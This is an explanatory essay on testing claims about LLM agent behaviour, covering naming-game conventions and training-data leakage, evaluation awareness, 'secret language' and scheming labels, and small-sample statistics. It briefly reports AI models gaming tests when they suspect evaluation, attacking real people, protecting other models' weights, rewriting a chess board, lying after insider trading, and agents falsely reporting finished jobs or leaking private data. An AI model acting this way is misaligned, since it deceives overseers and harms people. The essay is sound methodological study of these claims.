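C finishes with 300 points and the others with zero. Someone plays Q in every round, first A, then B, then D. This happens because an agent nearly always repeats a name after a match and nearly always takes its partner's name after a mismatch. When two agents disagree and both switch, they only trade names. If agents always followed these two habits, the number of agents using each name would never change and the group would never agree.

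Groups can escape this deadlock because agents also take account of earlier rounds, but Llama 3.1's response to those rounds depends on which letter was played when. By round 3, B has played M against Q and then Q against M. With this history, Llama 3.1 picks M 85% of the time. With the letters swapped, it picks Q only 45% of the time. The two rates would be the same if the letters were interchangeable.

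Because of this asymmetry, a majority for Q tends to shrink, while a majority for M doesn't. The four agents' probabilities of choosing M in round 3 add up to 3.0, so on average the majority for M holds. In the mirror-image game, which starts with three agents on Q and one on M, the average number choosing Q falls from 3 to 2.5.

### The objection

Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, raise two objections. One is that a line in the study's code hard-codes a rule from the classic naming game. In that game, each player keeps an inventory of names, and after a match both players delete every name except the one that matched. If the code does this, it would be trivial that agents repeat successful names.

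Their other objection is leakage, and it has four steps.

1. The models recognise the set-up as a coordination game, in which players gain by making the same choice.
2. They know that the best move after a match is to repeat it.
3. They know that such games end with everyone following one convention.
4. Agents acting on this knowledge would produce the same results as agents developing a convention for themselves, so the results can't show that the convention was spontaneous.

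Barrie and Törnberg tested the first three steps by showing the rules to 14 models, ten times each. They asked whether the set-up resembled any existing model or theory in social science, what the best move was after a success and how the game would "converge globally". Most models identified the set-up as a coordination game and recommended repeating a successful choice. Fewer predicted convergence, though many did.

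Like the recognition quiz in the PIMMUR audit, this shows what models can recognise when asked. The agents in the experiment had much less opportunity to show or use such knowledge, because their answers were limited to six tokens and had to begin with the chosen letter. They could not write about coordination games before choosing, though they could still have recognised the game. The 14 models also included only one of the original four, Llama 3, along with a later release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They did not include Llama 3.1, which supplied the most detailed evidence of bias.

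### Which steps survive

The objection about the code doesn't explain the results. In *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025) concede more than necessary by defending the inventory rule as a standard part of the naming game. According to their original paper, agents saw the full list of names every time, and the inventory rule belonged to a simple mathematical model used for comparison. The data fit that description. After a match on M, Llama 3.1 still chose Q about 1% of the time, and groups that remembered only Q abandoned it for M. Agents limited to their last successful name couldn't have done either. Rerunning the program without the disputed line would show what that line does.

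The first two steps of the leakage argument largely hold. Flint Ashery and colleagues don't deny that models can recognise a coordination game, and they accept that repeating a successful choice is a natural response to the prompt.

The third step is weaker because the models in the recognition test probably treated the game as one between two players, not a population. When Flint Ashery and colleagues asked models whether they were facing one player or many, every answer was one. A player who expects a single partner and sticks with the first successful name would make wider agreement harder, since different pairs start with different names. As the hand-worked game shows, even switching after every failure isn't enough. The knowledge shown in the test therefore doesn't produce group-wide agreement by itself.

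This doesn't fully rule out leakage, because both sides questioned models that hadn't yet played. After several mismatches with a supposedly familiar partner, a model might infer that the partners keep changing. Some human participants in an earlier naming-game experiment guessed this. Flint Ashery and colleagues think it's worth studying how a model's view of the game changes as it plays.

They also argue that committed minorities would fail to change the group's choice if agents were following a script towards a predetermined name. That is true of a rigid script, but an agent that has learned to coordinate would also switch if its partners kept choosing something else. The training data could also have included the finding that committed minorities can change a group's choice, since a 2018 experiment with people, which Baronchelli co-authored, put the threshold at about 25%. The thresholds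 in the AI study are better evidence against recall, because they ranged from 2% to 67%, which doesn't look like a remembered 25%.

The best evidence against the models following a script from their training data is that Llama 3.1 groups switched away from Q without a minority pushing them to. Everyone was earning 100 points per interaction by playing Q, so the textbook advice would be to keep playing it.

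Collective bias is also hard to attribute to leakage, since there is no well-known result that groups prefer M to Q. But it is misleading to say that the members have no bias alone, because this is true only when their memories are empty. The researchers found the uneven responses by giving a single model a written history, without any group. The bias comes from the histories that interaction produces and the way the model already tends to respond to them, so it is emergent only in the weak sense.

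Those habits presumably come from training, even if the group's result does not. The bias doesn't require the extra training that turns a model into a chatbot. Flint Ashery and colleagues tested a version of Llama 3.1 without that training, using two random strings of characters as names. The model chose them almost equally at first, but by the second interaction it chose one 63% of the time.

The phrase "observationally equivalent" is reasonable for convergence alone, which both explanations predict, but it doesn't fit the spontaneous abandonment of Q or the strong preference for M. The critics' worry might be decisive in another experiment. Flint Ashery and colleagues mention informal tests from early 2024 in which most models, when asked about their choices in a bargaining game, said they had based them on the existing literature.

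### Tests that could separate the explanations

Barrie and Törnberg suggest inventing a game that the models can't have seen. This is difficult in social science because the game must also reveal something interesting about people. A study that doesn't compare models with people is less constrained. In the shorthand study, for example, the models could be limited to colour names when describing objects, with an unusual fee for repeating a colour. Familiar tricks such as dropping vowels would then be useless. The models would still use general skills, but they couldn't copy an existing shorthand.

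Another option is to use models with known training data. Researchers could search the data for descriptions of the experiment, or train two models that differ only in whether their data include papers about it. If groups of copies of each model form conventions equally well, those papers weren't necessary. Training models for this purpose is expensive, and researchers would also have to remove papers on related games.

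It is easier to change the rules so that the published outcome is no longer the sensible one. Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, did this with 12 fairly small open-weight models. One game was the ultimatum game, in which one player offers another a share of 100 points. If the second player rejects the offer, both normally get nothing, yet people often reject offers below about a third. In the altered version, rejection paid the second player 40 points. A model that followed the payoffs would therefore reject offers of 33 and 37, while a model that followed the human pattern would accept them.

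Only one model, the reasoning model R1-Distill, had the threshold that the payoffs implied. Qwen3-32B rejected offers up to 30 and accepted 33 and 37. Bin Tareaf sees this as the clearest case of a memorised threshold, but Qwen3-32B had no threshold in the ordinary game, where a memorised one should have been just as useful. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer in both versions, which fits neither explanation. A model's failure to follow the payoffs doesn't prove that it is remembering an experiment.

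The altered Prisoner's Dilemma produced more convincing evidence of memorisation. In the standard game, people often betray their partners in the last round, when nobody can retaliate. Bin Tareaf changed the payoffs so that cooperation was always best. Qwen3-32B cooperated in all of the first nine rounds but still betrayed its partner in 32% of final rounds.

Bin Tareaf also asked the models whether they recognised the experiments, but their answers didn't predict their behaviour in any of the games. So recognition tests are a poor substitute for changing the payoffs, at least with these models.

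In Bin Tareaf's version of the naming game, 10 of the 12 models formed conventions, six of them suspiciously fast. In the five cases with detailed records, the agents matched on the first name in the list in each of the first 20 interactions. All the agents had seen the names in the same order, and the program replaced any unreadable answer with the first name, which could explain the matches without the models remembering the experiment.

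When each agent got its own shuffled list, the same five models took 75 to 129 interactions to reach agreement, compared with 50 before, the earliest point at which the program could detect agreement. They still settled on the same name as each other. Bin Tareaf concluded that the models shared a preference for the name itself, and that some negotiation took place once the agents no longer saw the names in the same order. Flint Ashery and colleagues had shuffled the lists from the start, but they found a similar shared preference when they offered the whole alphabet. Single agents overwhelmingly chose A, and so did the groups, which shows that agents like these can agree without influencing each other.

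Bin Tareaf reports that convention formation was "not reversed" when the payoffs rewarded mismatches, and treats this as evidence that it is robust. But the result also suggests leakage from the training data, because agents that keep agreeing when agreement loses them points are following a habit or a remembered pattern instead of the incentives.

Publishing a finding makes leakage harder to rule out in later studies. A model trained today may have the naming-game paper, the critique and the reply in its training data. If it forms conventions more readily than Llama 3 did, the reason could be greater ability or training on the published result.

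### Models that suspect a test

A model may also suspect that it is being tested without recognising the particular experiment. This suspicion, called evaluation awareness, has become common. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that evaluation awareness in Chinese models rose from almost none to nearly the level of American models within months. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), based on its tests of unreleased models, that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. Monitors typically read a model's reasoning as well as its actions, so a suspicion of being tested may also become harder to spot.

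A model can suspect it is being tested without acting on that suspicion. cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's audit of its model Claude Mythos 5.2 in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The audit used readings of the model's internal activity. In 43% of transcripts, an automated judge connected awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

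Some experiments have measured the effect directly. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) found that telling OpenAI's agents they were in an evaluation made no significant difference to their results. Telling them what the evaluation measured shifted their results substantially, with correct and incorrect descriptions having opposite effects.

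peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found a larger effect from a single line. The line said that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, and it cut the rate at which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut from 34% to 7%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, barely changed (57% to 53%). The experiment used one environment and took only a couple of days, and peralice calls the findings tentative. They don't necessarily conflict with those of Hsu and Arnesen, because the added line also hinted at what the benchmark measured.

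The naming-game study used models from 2023 and 2024, so its results offer little reassurance about models this alert to tests. In a new study of shorthand, the researcher could tell some pairs of models nothing about the purpose, others that the study is about abbreviations, and the rest that it is about politeness. If the shorthand disappears in the politeness version, it probably depended on what the models thought the researcher wanted. If it appears at similar rates in all three versions, the models' guesses about the purpose probably don't explain it.

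A model's suspicion of a test isn't a reason to dismiss what it did. During a UK AISI evaluation in July 2026, Mythos 5 tried to attack real people unconnected to the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation and found that the model frequently concluded, for invalid reasons, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people.

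## Description: whether the behaviour is what it is called

Suppose the shorthand in the invented study has passed every test so far. The models wrote it themselves without being told to, it appears only with a partner, and nothing like it turns up in the training data. The researcher still has only a list of messages such as "red broken". Calling them abbreviations adds very little to that evidence. Calling them a "protocol" adds the claim that the models follow agreed rules, and "language" adds that the models can combine meanings in new ways. "Secret language" adds that outsiders can't understand the messages, or even that the models don't want them to.

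Many words used for AI have a modest technical sense and a much richer everyday one. Travis LaCroix, Fintan Mallory and Sasha Luccioni call the strategic use of such words "strategic polysemy", in a paper that Liberman (2026) brought to linguists' attention in *"Basically pleasant bureaucrat" vs. "Sexy murder poet"*. An engineer can call any system of signals a language, so evidence that machines agreed on a few signals easily becomes a headline about machines with their own language.

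### What would count against a label

A label is only worth arguing about if some observation could show it to be wrong.

| Label | What it adds to the transcript | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Language | The messages carry meanings that agents can recombine | The partner does just as well with scrambled messages |
| Religion | Agents share beliefs that guide what they do | Agents quote the scripture but act like agents that never read it |
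| Negotiation | Each side adjusts its offers to the other's | An agent makes the same concessions when its partner's offers come from another conversation |
| Scheming | A model covertly pursues a goal that its users don't want | The model does the same when it has nothing to gain, or says openly what it is doing |

The IT company Cognizant (2026) reported a new religion in a simulated world of agents. Its researchers had planted a satirical scripture with six commandments about ranking well with language models. Only eight agents read the original, but according to Cognizant this "was enough to start a whole new religion". In a heading of the same account, Cognizant calls the result an ethical framework, which is a different claim. The planted text described itself as a holy grail and an eternal doctrine, so agents that copied its wording would sound religious whatever they did next. To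 test the label, Cognizant could plant the same six rules in a second world as "Search ranking guidelines". If they spread just as well and had the same effect on the agents' work, "religion" would describe the document's title rather than the agents' behaviour.

The word "scheming" needs similar care. Fortune's *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* (2026) covers experiments by researchers at Berkeley and Santa Cruz on seven models. The reported behaviours included inflating another model's performance review and saving its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. An inflated review could be an attempt to protect the other model, or the reviewing model might rate every model generously. If it gives equally good reviews when no model faces a shutdown, "protect" is the wrong word. Saving another model's weights is much harder to explain as leniency. "Secretly"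 needs its own evidence, such as a model giving a false account of what it did.

### Morgan's canon and the opposite error

In 1894 the psychologist Conwy Lloyd Morgan proposed that we shouldn't credit an animal's action to a higher mental process if a lower one is enough to explain it, a rule now known as Morgan's canon. His fox terrier, Tony, could open a gate by lifting the latch with his head. Morgan had watched him push his head through the railings in various places until the latch happened to lift, and then get gradually quicker at it. A visitor who hadn't seen this might have concluded that Tony understood latches.

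A lower explanation of the shorthand is that each model copies the wording in its context. A higher one is that each model keeps track of what its partner needs to know. The researcher can test between them by adding a second broken red object to the set. A model that only copies will keep writing "red broken", even though that now describes two objects, while a model that keeps track of its partner's needs will add a word to distinguish them.

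The canon is harder to apply to language models than to dogs because "lower" and "higher" come from a ranking of animal abilities. Writing a paragraph about inventing a private code would be extraordinary for a chimpanzee, but it is easy for a language model because people have written plenty of such paragraphs. Using the code consistently for a hundred messages may be much harder. It therefore makes sense to compare what is easy and what is hard for the model in question.

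The opposite error is to explain away a real ability. The primatologist Frans de Waal called this "anthropodenial" when people do it to animals. With language models, it often takes the form "it's just predicting the next word". That is true of everything a model writes, from working code to nonsense, so it can't help tell them apart. In a later edition of the same book, Morgan warned against misusing his canon in this way, adding that it doesn't exclude a higher explanation if there is independent evidence that the animal has the ability.

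### Washoe, Koko and Nim

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) uses the history of ape-language research as a warning to people who study scheming in AI. In the 1960s, Allen and Beatrix Gardner began to raise a young chimpanzee called Washoe almost like a human child and taught her American Sign Language. She learned to use 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan, she seemed to invent a new phrase by signing "water bird". Francine Patterson's gorilla Koko learned more than 1,000 signs, and in 1978 Patterson declared that language was no longer exclusive to humans.

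Herbert Terrace, a psychologist at Columbia University, at first hoped that his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, would one day interpret for wild apes. He documented every interaction between Nim and the trainers and counted the signs. After watching the videos for many hours, he realised that the trainers were unconsciously prompting Nim to make the signs that suited the situation.

The same thing had happened with Clever Hans, a horse in early twentieth-century Berlin that seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans failed when the questioner didn't know the answer or stood out of sight. The horse had been stopping in response to the questioner's involuntary cues. Summerfield and colleagues describe the cue as a breath, while Pfungst emphasised slight head movements. Nobody had cheated, and the questioners were surprised too.

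Besides the problem of unconscious cueing, the early researchers lacked a null hypothesis, a duller explanation that makes its own predictions. Terrace supplied one: the apes had learned that producing lots of signs for things they wanted got them a treat sooner. If so, longer strings of signs should contain more repetition but no more grammar. Nim's famous 16-sign "sentence" fits this prediction well, because it consisted entirely of "give", "orange", "me", "eat" and "you" in various orders.

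"Water bird" is a harder case because it fitted the scene so well. Washoe was looking at both water and a bird, so she may have named them one after the other. It also matters how many other combinations she produced. If an ape makes 2,000 combinations and one in 200 suits the scene by luck, an enthusiastic observer would have ten impressive examples to write down and could easily forget the other 1,990.

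People who study conversations between chatbots have a big advantage over Terrace because they can save every message automatically and start again with identical copies of the models. Otherwise, they face similar risks. A moderator who passes on the most interesting replies may cue the models without noticing, and anyone who reads thousands of messages will find a few that seem profound.

### Four recommendations and the objections to them

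Summerfield and colleagues make four recommendations for research on scheming. They suit other labels equally well.

1. Don't base strong claims on anecdotes alone. A striking transcript should come with a count of how often the behaviour occurred and a clear description of the circumstances.
2. Include control conditions that could rule out a duller explanation.
3. Define the theory under test, including what would count as evidence for it.
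4. Avoid unduly mentalistic language, such as "pretends" or "wants", unless the experiment supports it.

An example from Summerfield and colleagues shows why the control has to match the claim. In a study of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance), researchers instructed a model to give wrong answers to questions about dangerous information, and it did. The study had a control without the instruction, but the comparison only showed that the model follows instructions. Another example shows how a cover story can affect the way behaviour is interpreted. If researchers tell a model to reach a goal at all costs and also to shut itself down, any wavering looks like a fight for survival. Summerfield and colleagues point out that a model told to recommend one dessert, and also told that another is better, might waver in the same way without alarming anyone.

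They also discuss a study of AI systems that cheated at chess. OpenAI's o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, which they accept as good evidence of hacking. But the study's definition of a hack also included unexpected moves, on the grounds that the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, so a blunder could count as a hack.

Summerfield and colleagues criticise some researchers who had been careful about their own claims. In one study, a model traded on insider information and then lied about it. The researchers described this as an existence proof from a single example and drew no conclusions about how likely such behaviour is in practice. Part of Summerfield and colleagues' complaint is that other people then cite cautious results as firm evidence.

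Summerfield and colleagues also try to answer objections. One is that anecdotes are good enough for anyone concerned with the worst case. They reply that an isolated event may reflect random variation, just as one wrong line call doesn't show that a tennis player is a cheat. That is right for claims about how a model tends to behave, but a claim that a behaviour can occur needs only one well-recorded case. Another objection is that models openly write about scheming in their reasoning. Summerfield and colleagues accept this as suggestive but caution that the written reasoning may reflect only part of what determines the answer.

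They concede that AI improves so quickly that a study could be useless by the time it had every possible control. Their paper is from July 2025, and the evidence has improved since. For example, Järviniemi and colleagues' reconstruction of Mythos 5's attack resembles Terrace's counting much more than the story of the swan.

### Secret languages

A message between models can be hard to read because it is shorthand, garbled text or a code. Shorthand leaves out what an informed reader can fill in. Garbled text has lost its meaning for everyone, including the model receiving it. A code pairs signs with meanings consistently, so anyone who learns the pairings can read it and write new messages in it. Calling a code "secret" may mean only that outsiders don't know it yet, or that the models are hiding something, which is a claim that needs much more evidence.

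Odd text may not be communication at all. Belshaw's *Can LLMs invent a "private language"?*, a post about a system card for Anthropic's models, quotes a line from a training run that includes "J♥→Q♠", "cell-✗-FULL" and a long scream. Anyone who plays the card game FreeCell can probably read the first two: the jack of hearts goes on the queen of spades, and there is no free cell for another card. The model was apparently working alone, and it wrote normally when it addressed a user. Belshaw sensibly calls the odd text compression rather than language.

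#### Facebook's negotiating bots

In 2017, Facebook researchers trained bots to negotiate over how to divide a set of items, with each bot scoring points for the items it got. When two bots learned by negotiating with each other, with no reward for keeping to proper English, their messages turned into repetitive strings such as "to me to me to me". News outlets ran headlines like the World Economic Forum's *A Facebook chatbot recently created its own non-human language* (2017), and many reported that Facebook had shut the bots down in a panic. The researchers had only changed the settings because they wanted bots that could negotiate with people, as Fortune (2026) explains in an article about Moltbook.

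The experiment measured negotiating scores, and the people who called the messages unintelligible had only read them. SmarterArticles' *AI Agents Did Not Invent a Secret Language* (2026) notes that the strings scored well, which leaves open whether they meant anything. Repetition could have stood for a number, with five repeats meaning a demand for five items. But a bot might also get good deals by making much the same demand every time, whatever its partner wrote. Changing the number of repeats in a message and watching the partner's response would have shown which was happening. The transcripts show garbled English, and whether it was also a code is untested.

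#### The Emergence study

The strongest recent claim comes from Emergence's simulated towns. Euronews reported that "up to half" of messages were unintelligible, while SmarterArticles gives figures by model. In the first days, the share of messages that human reviewers couldn't follow reached about 55% for Google's Gemini, 50% for OpenAI's model, over 40% for Claude and 20% for DeepSeek. Messages from agents running on Qwen and Mistral remained broadly readable. "Up to half" is therefore close to the maximum, and some towns had hardly any unintelligible messages.

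These percentages depend on how much the reviewers knew. Someone who joins an office after two weeks and reads one e-mail may not understand it either. A better measure would compare reviewers who see one message with reviewers who have read everything since the first day. A language that agents build together should become harder for newcomers as conventions accumulate, so if half of a model's messages were already baffling within days, part of the reason may be the model's usual style when writing to other agents. Messages from the first hour, or from an agent writing alone, would provide a baseline.

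The coinages are easier to understand than one would expect from the percentages. Claude agents used "name-first" to mean putting one's own name to a claim, and OpenAI agents used "clean null" to mean a verified absence of a signal. In the town that mixed models, "cold read" appeared 1,472 times and meant a check by someone with no stake in the result. A Mistral agent coined "the ledger remembers", a warning that past actions would count against an agent, and agents used it more than 5,000 times. Yet Mistral's messages were among the most readable, so agents can coin expressions without becoming unintelligible.

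In *LANGUAGE AND INNOVATION*, the linguist Tony Thorne (2026) used ChatGPT as a fresh reader, asking it to translate five of the baffling sentences. It rendered "A paper that ate three cold hands and got more honest each time" as a document that became more accurate each time three people reviewed it. That is nearly right, but in the towns "cold hands" were independent reviewers. ChatGPT got the gist from ordinary English but missed the independence, which was the part of the meaning that the agents had made up.

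Another sentence included "demurrage", which ChatGPT's explanation defined as a charge for delay. In monetary theory, it means a charge for holding money, which probably fits better in a town with its own currency and a central bank. ChatGPT's explanation also included a caveat that "Article 5" couldn't be identified in the sentence "Your spine is the hemorrhage. Article 5 IS the scalpel." The towns had a constitution, which Emergence has published, so a reader with the right document could probably identify the article, though the meaning of "spine" may remain unclear.

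Thorne's exercise is a useful start, but it can't show that all five sentences had a meaning. Asking ChatGPT for a translation assumes that there is something to translate, and a chatbot can produce a fluent paraphrase of almost anything. Thorne could add decoys with the nouns swapped around. If ChatGPT translated "a hand that ate three cold papers" just as confidently, its translations would be poor evidence that the originals made sense.

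So far, Emergence has shown jargon and shorthand, mixed with metaphors that may mean very little. Downes (2026), in *AI agents are developing odd dialects humans struggle to follow*, reports that agents used less slang when different models took part. That would make sense if some of the slang depended on habits that copies of one model share, but only one of the eight towns mixed models. According to SmarterArticles, Emergence has not yet released the full transcripts, and outsiders would need them to check how consistently agents used each term.

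#### Invented but not secret

AI agents can invent a vocabulary that people are able to interpret. 张 (2026), in *AI智能体可自发形成一套词汇体系* ("AI agents can spontaneously form a vocabulary"), reports on a study by researchers in Brussels and Namur. The agents were given no words, so they invented their own and adjusted what each word covered according to whether they had understood each other. This worked on 37 datasets, from the chemistry of wine to pictures of birds. People can work out what each word refers to because it is tied to a typical pattern in the data.

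Models can also develop a notation because someone asks them to. In *When LLMs Develop Languages* (2026), researchers had models devise compact notations for reasoning, then kept those that led to correct answers with fewer tokens, whether or not people could read them. This is a good measure of whether a notation works, but despite its title, the paper shows only that models can develop one when asked.

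"Encryption" is an even stronger label than "secret". *The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) applies it to an agent's proposal on Moltbook for a notation with 256 basic symbols, such as Δ for transformation and ⊕ for creation. Encryption makes a message unreadable to anyone without the key, but this agent explained its symbols in public and said that the aim was to save tokens. In another case, agents did use cryptography, but to show who wrote a message rather than to hide its contents. According to Baronchelli, some agents on the message board behind the attack on Hugging Face signed their messages after others had impersonated them.

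| Case | What the researchers measured | Who or what judged the messages | Best description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, 2017 | Points from negotiation | People reading transcripts | Garbled English, possibly with an untested code |
| Emergence, 2026 | Share of messages that people couldn't follow, and counts of phrases | Human reviewers | Jargon, shorthand and unclear metaphor |
| Brussels and Namur, 2026 | Successful communication about data | The agents' success, with meanings that people can trace | A learnable vocabulary |
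| *When LLMs Develop Languages* | Correct answers and tokens used | The models' results | A working notation, made on request |

### Testing a code with a fresh partner

The best test of a code is whether a fresh model, with none of the earlier conversation in its context, can learn it from examples and use it for new messages. Suppose the two chatbots in the invented study now write "ka lo" for a red cup, "mi lo" for a blue cup and "ka su" for a red jug. The researcher shows these pairs to a fresh model and then gives it a new message, "mi su". If it picks the blue jug, it has learned that "mi" means blue and "su" means jug. A model that had only memorised the three names would have to guess.

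A longer test might use 20 new messages, with four objects to choose from each time. Guessing would give about five correct answers on average, and ten or more only 1.4% of the time. The researcher should also test the original partner and a fresh model that has not seen any examples.

| Fresh model, no examples | Fresh model, with examples | Original partner | Likely description |
|---|---|---|---|
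| Good | Good | Good | Shorthand that anyone can read |
| Guessing | Good | Good | A learnable code |
| Guessing | Guessing | Good | Perhaps a code that needs more examples or shared history |
| Guessing | Guessing | Guessing | Garbling |

As a further control, the researcher can pair the example messages with the wrong objects. A fresh model that still does well isn't relying on the examples. The fresh model should then write messages for the original pair, because recognising a code is easier than using it.

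The fresh partners in the test should include a different model and a person, since a copy of the same model may guess an abbreviation correctly because it would have chosen the same one. Schmidt Sciences lists this kind of substitution among its safety concerns. If a person can't take over from an agent in the middle of a job, the agents' communication has become a practical problem, whether or not it counts as a language. GlossoGen is meant to address several open questions, including how agents pass their conventions on to newcomers.

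*AI learns languages in a similar way to humans*, from the University of Gothenburg, describes an experiment with colour names. Each new generation of agents saw the previous generation's dialogues, then played the same communication game with each other. The resulting colour systems resembled those of human languages. The new agents could also change what they had learned, so the experiment shows that a naming system can pass to newcomers, though not necessarily intact.

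For a single piece of jargon, the test needs new situations instead of new combinations. A fresh model could read 20 passages containing "cold read" and then decide whether a budget's author or a stranger may give it one. Agents' actions can also provide evidence. Baronchelli reports that "HOLD", "VETO" and "STOP" acquired practical force on the Hugging Face message board. If agents regularly stop work after a "STOP" and carry on without one, the word has a function, even if nobody can say what the agents understand by it.

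Baronchelli and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents in the wild spontaneously develop shared vocabularies*, have some of the best evidence for a label, though "shared vocabulary" is a fairly modest one. They tracked names that agents coined in more than 2.5 million messages from eight simulated towns, 40 grid worlds and a public social network. Agents coined many names, but few caught on, and those that spread through a town within hours were mostly names for tools and proposals. In follow-up experiments, agents also named objects that had no distinguishing features, and separate populations settled on different names. A name for a featureless object can't be a shortened description of it, and the differences between populations make it unlikely that the agents were all just using the word the model was most likely to produce. These results support the label well, but they don't show that the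 agents developed a language.

None of these tests shows that models intend to keep their messages secret. To test that, a researcher could tell some pairs that people are reading the channel and others that nobody is. If the messages become harder to read only among pairs told that people are reading, hiding is a serious possibility. If they become harder to read only when the task deducts points for each word, the models are probably just shortening them.

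## Sample size: what a few runs can show

The five conversations in the invented study can support some claims but not others. Objecting that the sample is too small is therefore useful only if the critic says which claim it is too small to support.

### One good example

Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026), in *Agents of Chaos*, make the best case for small studies. They set up six agents with e-mail accounts, long-term memory and their own virtual computers, and invited twenty AI researchers to spend two weeks trying to break them. The paper presents eleven case studies of things going wrong. Agents obeyed people who weren't their owners, gave out private information and reported finishing jobs they hadn't finished. Shapira and colleagues argue that it takes a lot of evidence to show that a system is robust, but only one counterexample to show that it is vulnerable. They say they were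 not trying to estimate failure rates.

One disclosure, if genuine, is enough to refute the claim that agents like these never disclose private information. The evidence here is unusually good. Shapira and colleagues link the case studies to raw logs of the chats and the agents' sessions, so readers can check who wrote what. They sometimes had evidence from outside the conversation too. For example, one agent claimed that a confidential message was gone, but its owner checked the mailbox and found it still there.

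The argument from counterexamples doesn't extend to rates, because readers can't turn eleven failures into a percentage without knowing how many attempts the researchers made. The paper describes some unsuccessful attempts, which is more than most reports do, but it doesn't give a full count. Even a full count would only apply to agents under attack by experts.

A single episode can't show whether the model, the memory files or the visitor's persistence caused a failure. To find out, someone would have to repeat the episode with one of them changed. People also started most of the agents' actions and gave most of the high-level direction, so the failures are better evidence of how agents respond to people than of what they do on their own.

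Comparing the agents is just as difficult. Four ran on the model Kimi K2.5 and shared one chat server, while the other two ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and shared another. If the Kimi agents had failed more often, the reason could have been the model, the server or the people who used it.

Doctors have long published reports of single cases. *Advancing medicine one research note at a time* lists AIDS and penicillin among the discoveries that began with case reports. The list is a good argument for publishing odd observations, but it leaves out the case reports that led nowhere, so it doesn't show that such reports are usually right.

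Biologists reported tool use in puffins based on two birds that had each touched their feathers with a stick, one of them in an 11-second video. They thought two cases were unlikely to be chance. Sándor and Miklósi (2020), in *How to Report Anecdotal Observations?*, went through dozens of other bird videos and found that puffins pick up sticks fairly often and shake their heads while carrying nest material. A stick could easily brush against a bird's chest now and then. The observations were real, but without an estimate of how often that happens, nobody can say whether two cases are surprising.

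Sándor and Miklósi recommend that anyone who reports a rare behaviour estimate how common similar actions are. Estimating this is far easier for chatbots than for puffins. The researcher could count how many of a few hundred ordinary conversations about household objects contain abbreviations that the partner repeats.

### Three conversations out of five

In the invented study, three of the five conversations contained a shorthand. That is an observed rate of 60%, but many other true rates could have produced the same result. The exact 95% confidence interval, which gives the range of rates that fit the result reasonably well, runs from about 15% to 95%. If the true rate were at the lower limit, 14.7%, three or more conversations out of five would contain a shorthand only 2.5% of the time. If it were at the upper limit, 94.7%, three or fewer would do so only 2.5% of the time.

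There are several ways to calculate an interval, and with five runs the choice matters.

| Method | Three of five (pairs) | None of five (controls) |
|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 17% to 103% | 0% to 0% |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 15% to 95% | 0% to 52% |
| Wilson | 23% to 88% | 0% to 43% |
| Bayesian, all rates equally likely beforehand | 22% to 88% | 0.4% to 46% |

The normal approximation, which most people learn first, gives an interval here that extends above 100%, and it would imply that five controls without a shorthand prove that lone models never develop one. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested these methods on simulated data and found that the normal approximation usually gives intervals that are much too narrow when there are few observations. They prefer the Wilson or Bayesian interval to the exact one, which tends to be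 somewhat too wide. For the pairs, all three of these intervals span at least 65 percentage points. With 30 conversations out of 50, the observed rate would still be 60%, but the exact interval would narrow to about 45% to 74%.

Three of the five pairs had a shorthand, and none of the five controls did. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of a split at least this uneven if having a partner made no difference. There are 120 ways to pick three sessions out of ten. In 10 of them all three are pairs, and in another 10 all three are controls, so the two-sided *p* value is 20/120, or 0.17. That isn't significant by the usual standard of 0.05, but it isn't evidence that the partner was irrelevant either. With five sessions of each kind, the difference must be at least four sessions to be significant.

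Bowyer and colleagues warn that Fisher's test is also conservative with small samples, and a Bayesian calculation gives a more favourable result. If every rate was equally likely beforehand for both pairs and lone models, the probability that pairs have the higher rate is 97%. Fisher's test corresponds to starting from extreme assumptions that favour the controls, and even then the probability is 92%. These figures sound much more impressive than a *p* value of 0.17, but both calculations assume that the two rates differ, which rules out the possibility that the partner makes no difference.

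Some studies have too few runs to produce a significant result, whatever the data. Six runs can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways. The most extreme result is that all three runs in one group score higher than all three in the other. Two of the 20 divisions give this result, because either group could be the higher one, so an exact two-sided test can't give a *p* value below 2/20, or 0.10. Zheng and colleagues got this value in a side experiment on memory that compared three runs with three, and they rightly called it exploratory. One more run in each group would lower the minimum to 2/70, or about 0.03.

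Smith and Little (2018) defend small samples in *Small is beautiful*. They point out that Hermann Ebbinghaus discovered his law of forgetting by testing only himself, and that studies of vision often have two or three participants. These results have held up well, but each participant made a huge number of carefully controlled judgements. The equivalent for chatbots would be one pair of models in a thousand fresh conversations, whereas the invented study has one pair in five conversations. Three observers can also stand for many because vision differs little from person to person, while chatbots differ a lot, as Eichhorn and colleagues found when they gave several models a message board.

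### Ten agents in one run

A study of a large group of interacting agents can still have a small sample. If nine of ten agents in a group adopt the same abbreviation, they may not be nine independent successes, because the second agent may have copied the first, and the third may have copied them both. Counting observations that depend on each other as if they were independent is called pseudoreplication.

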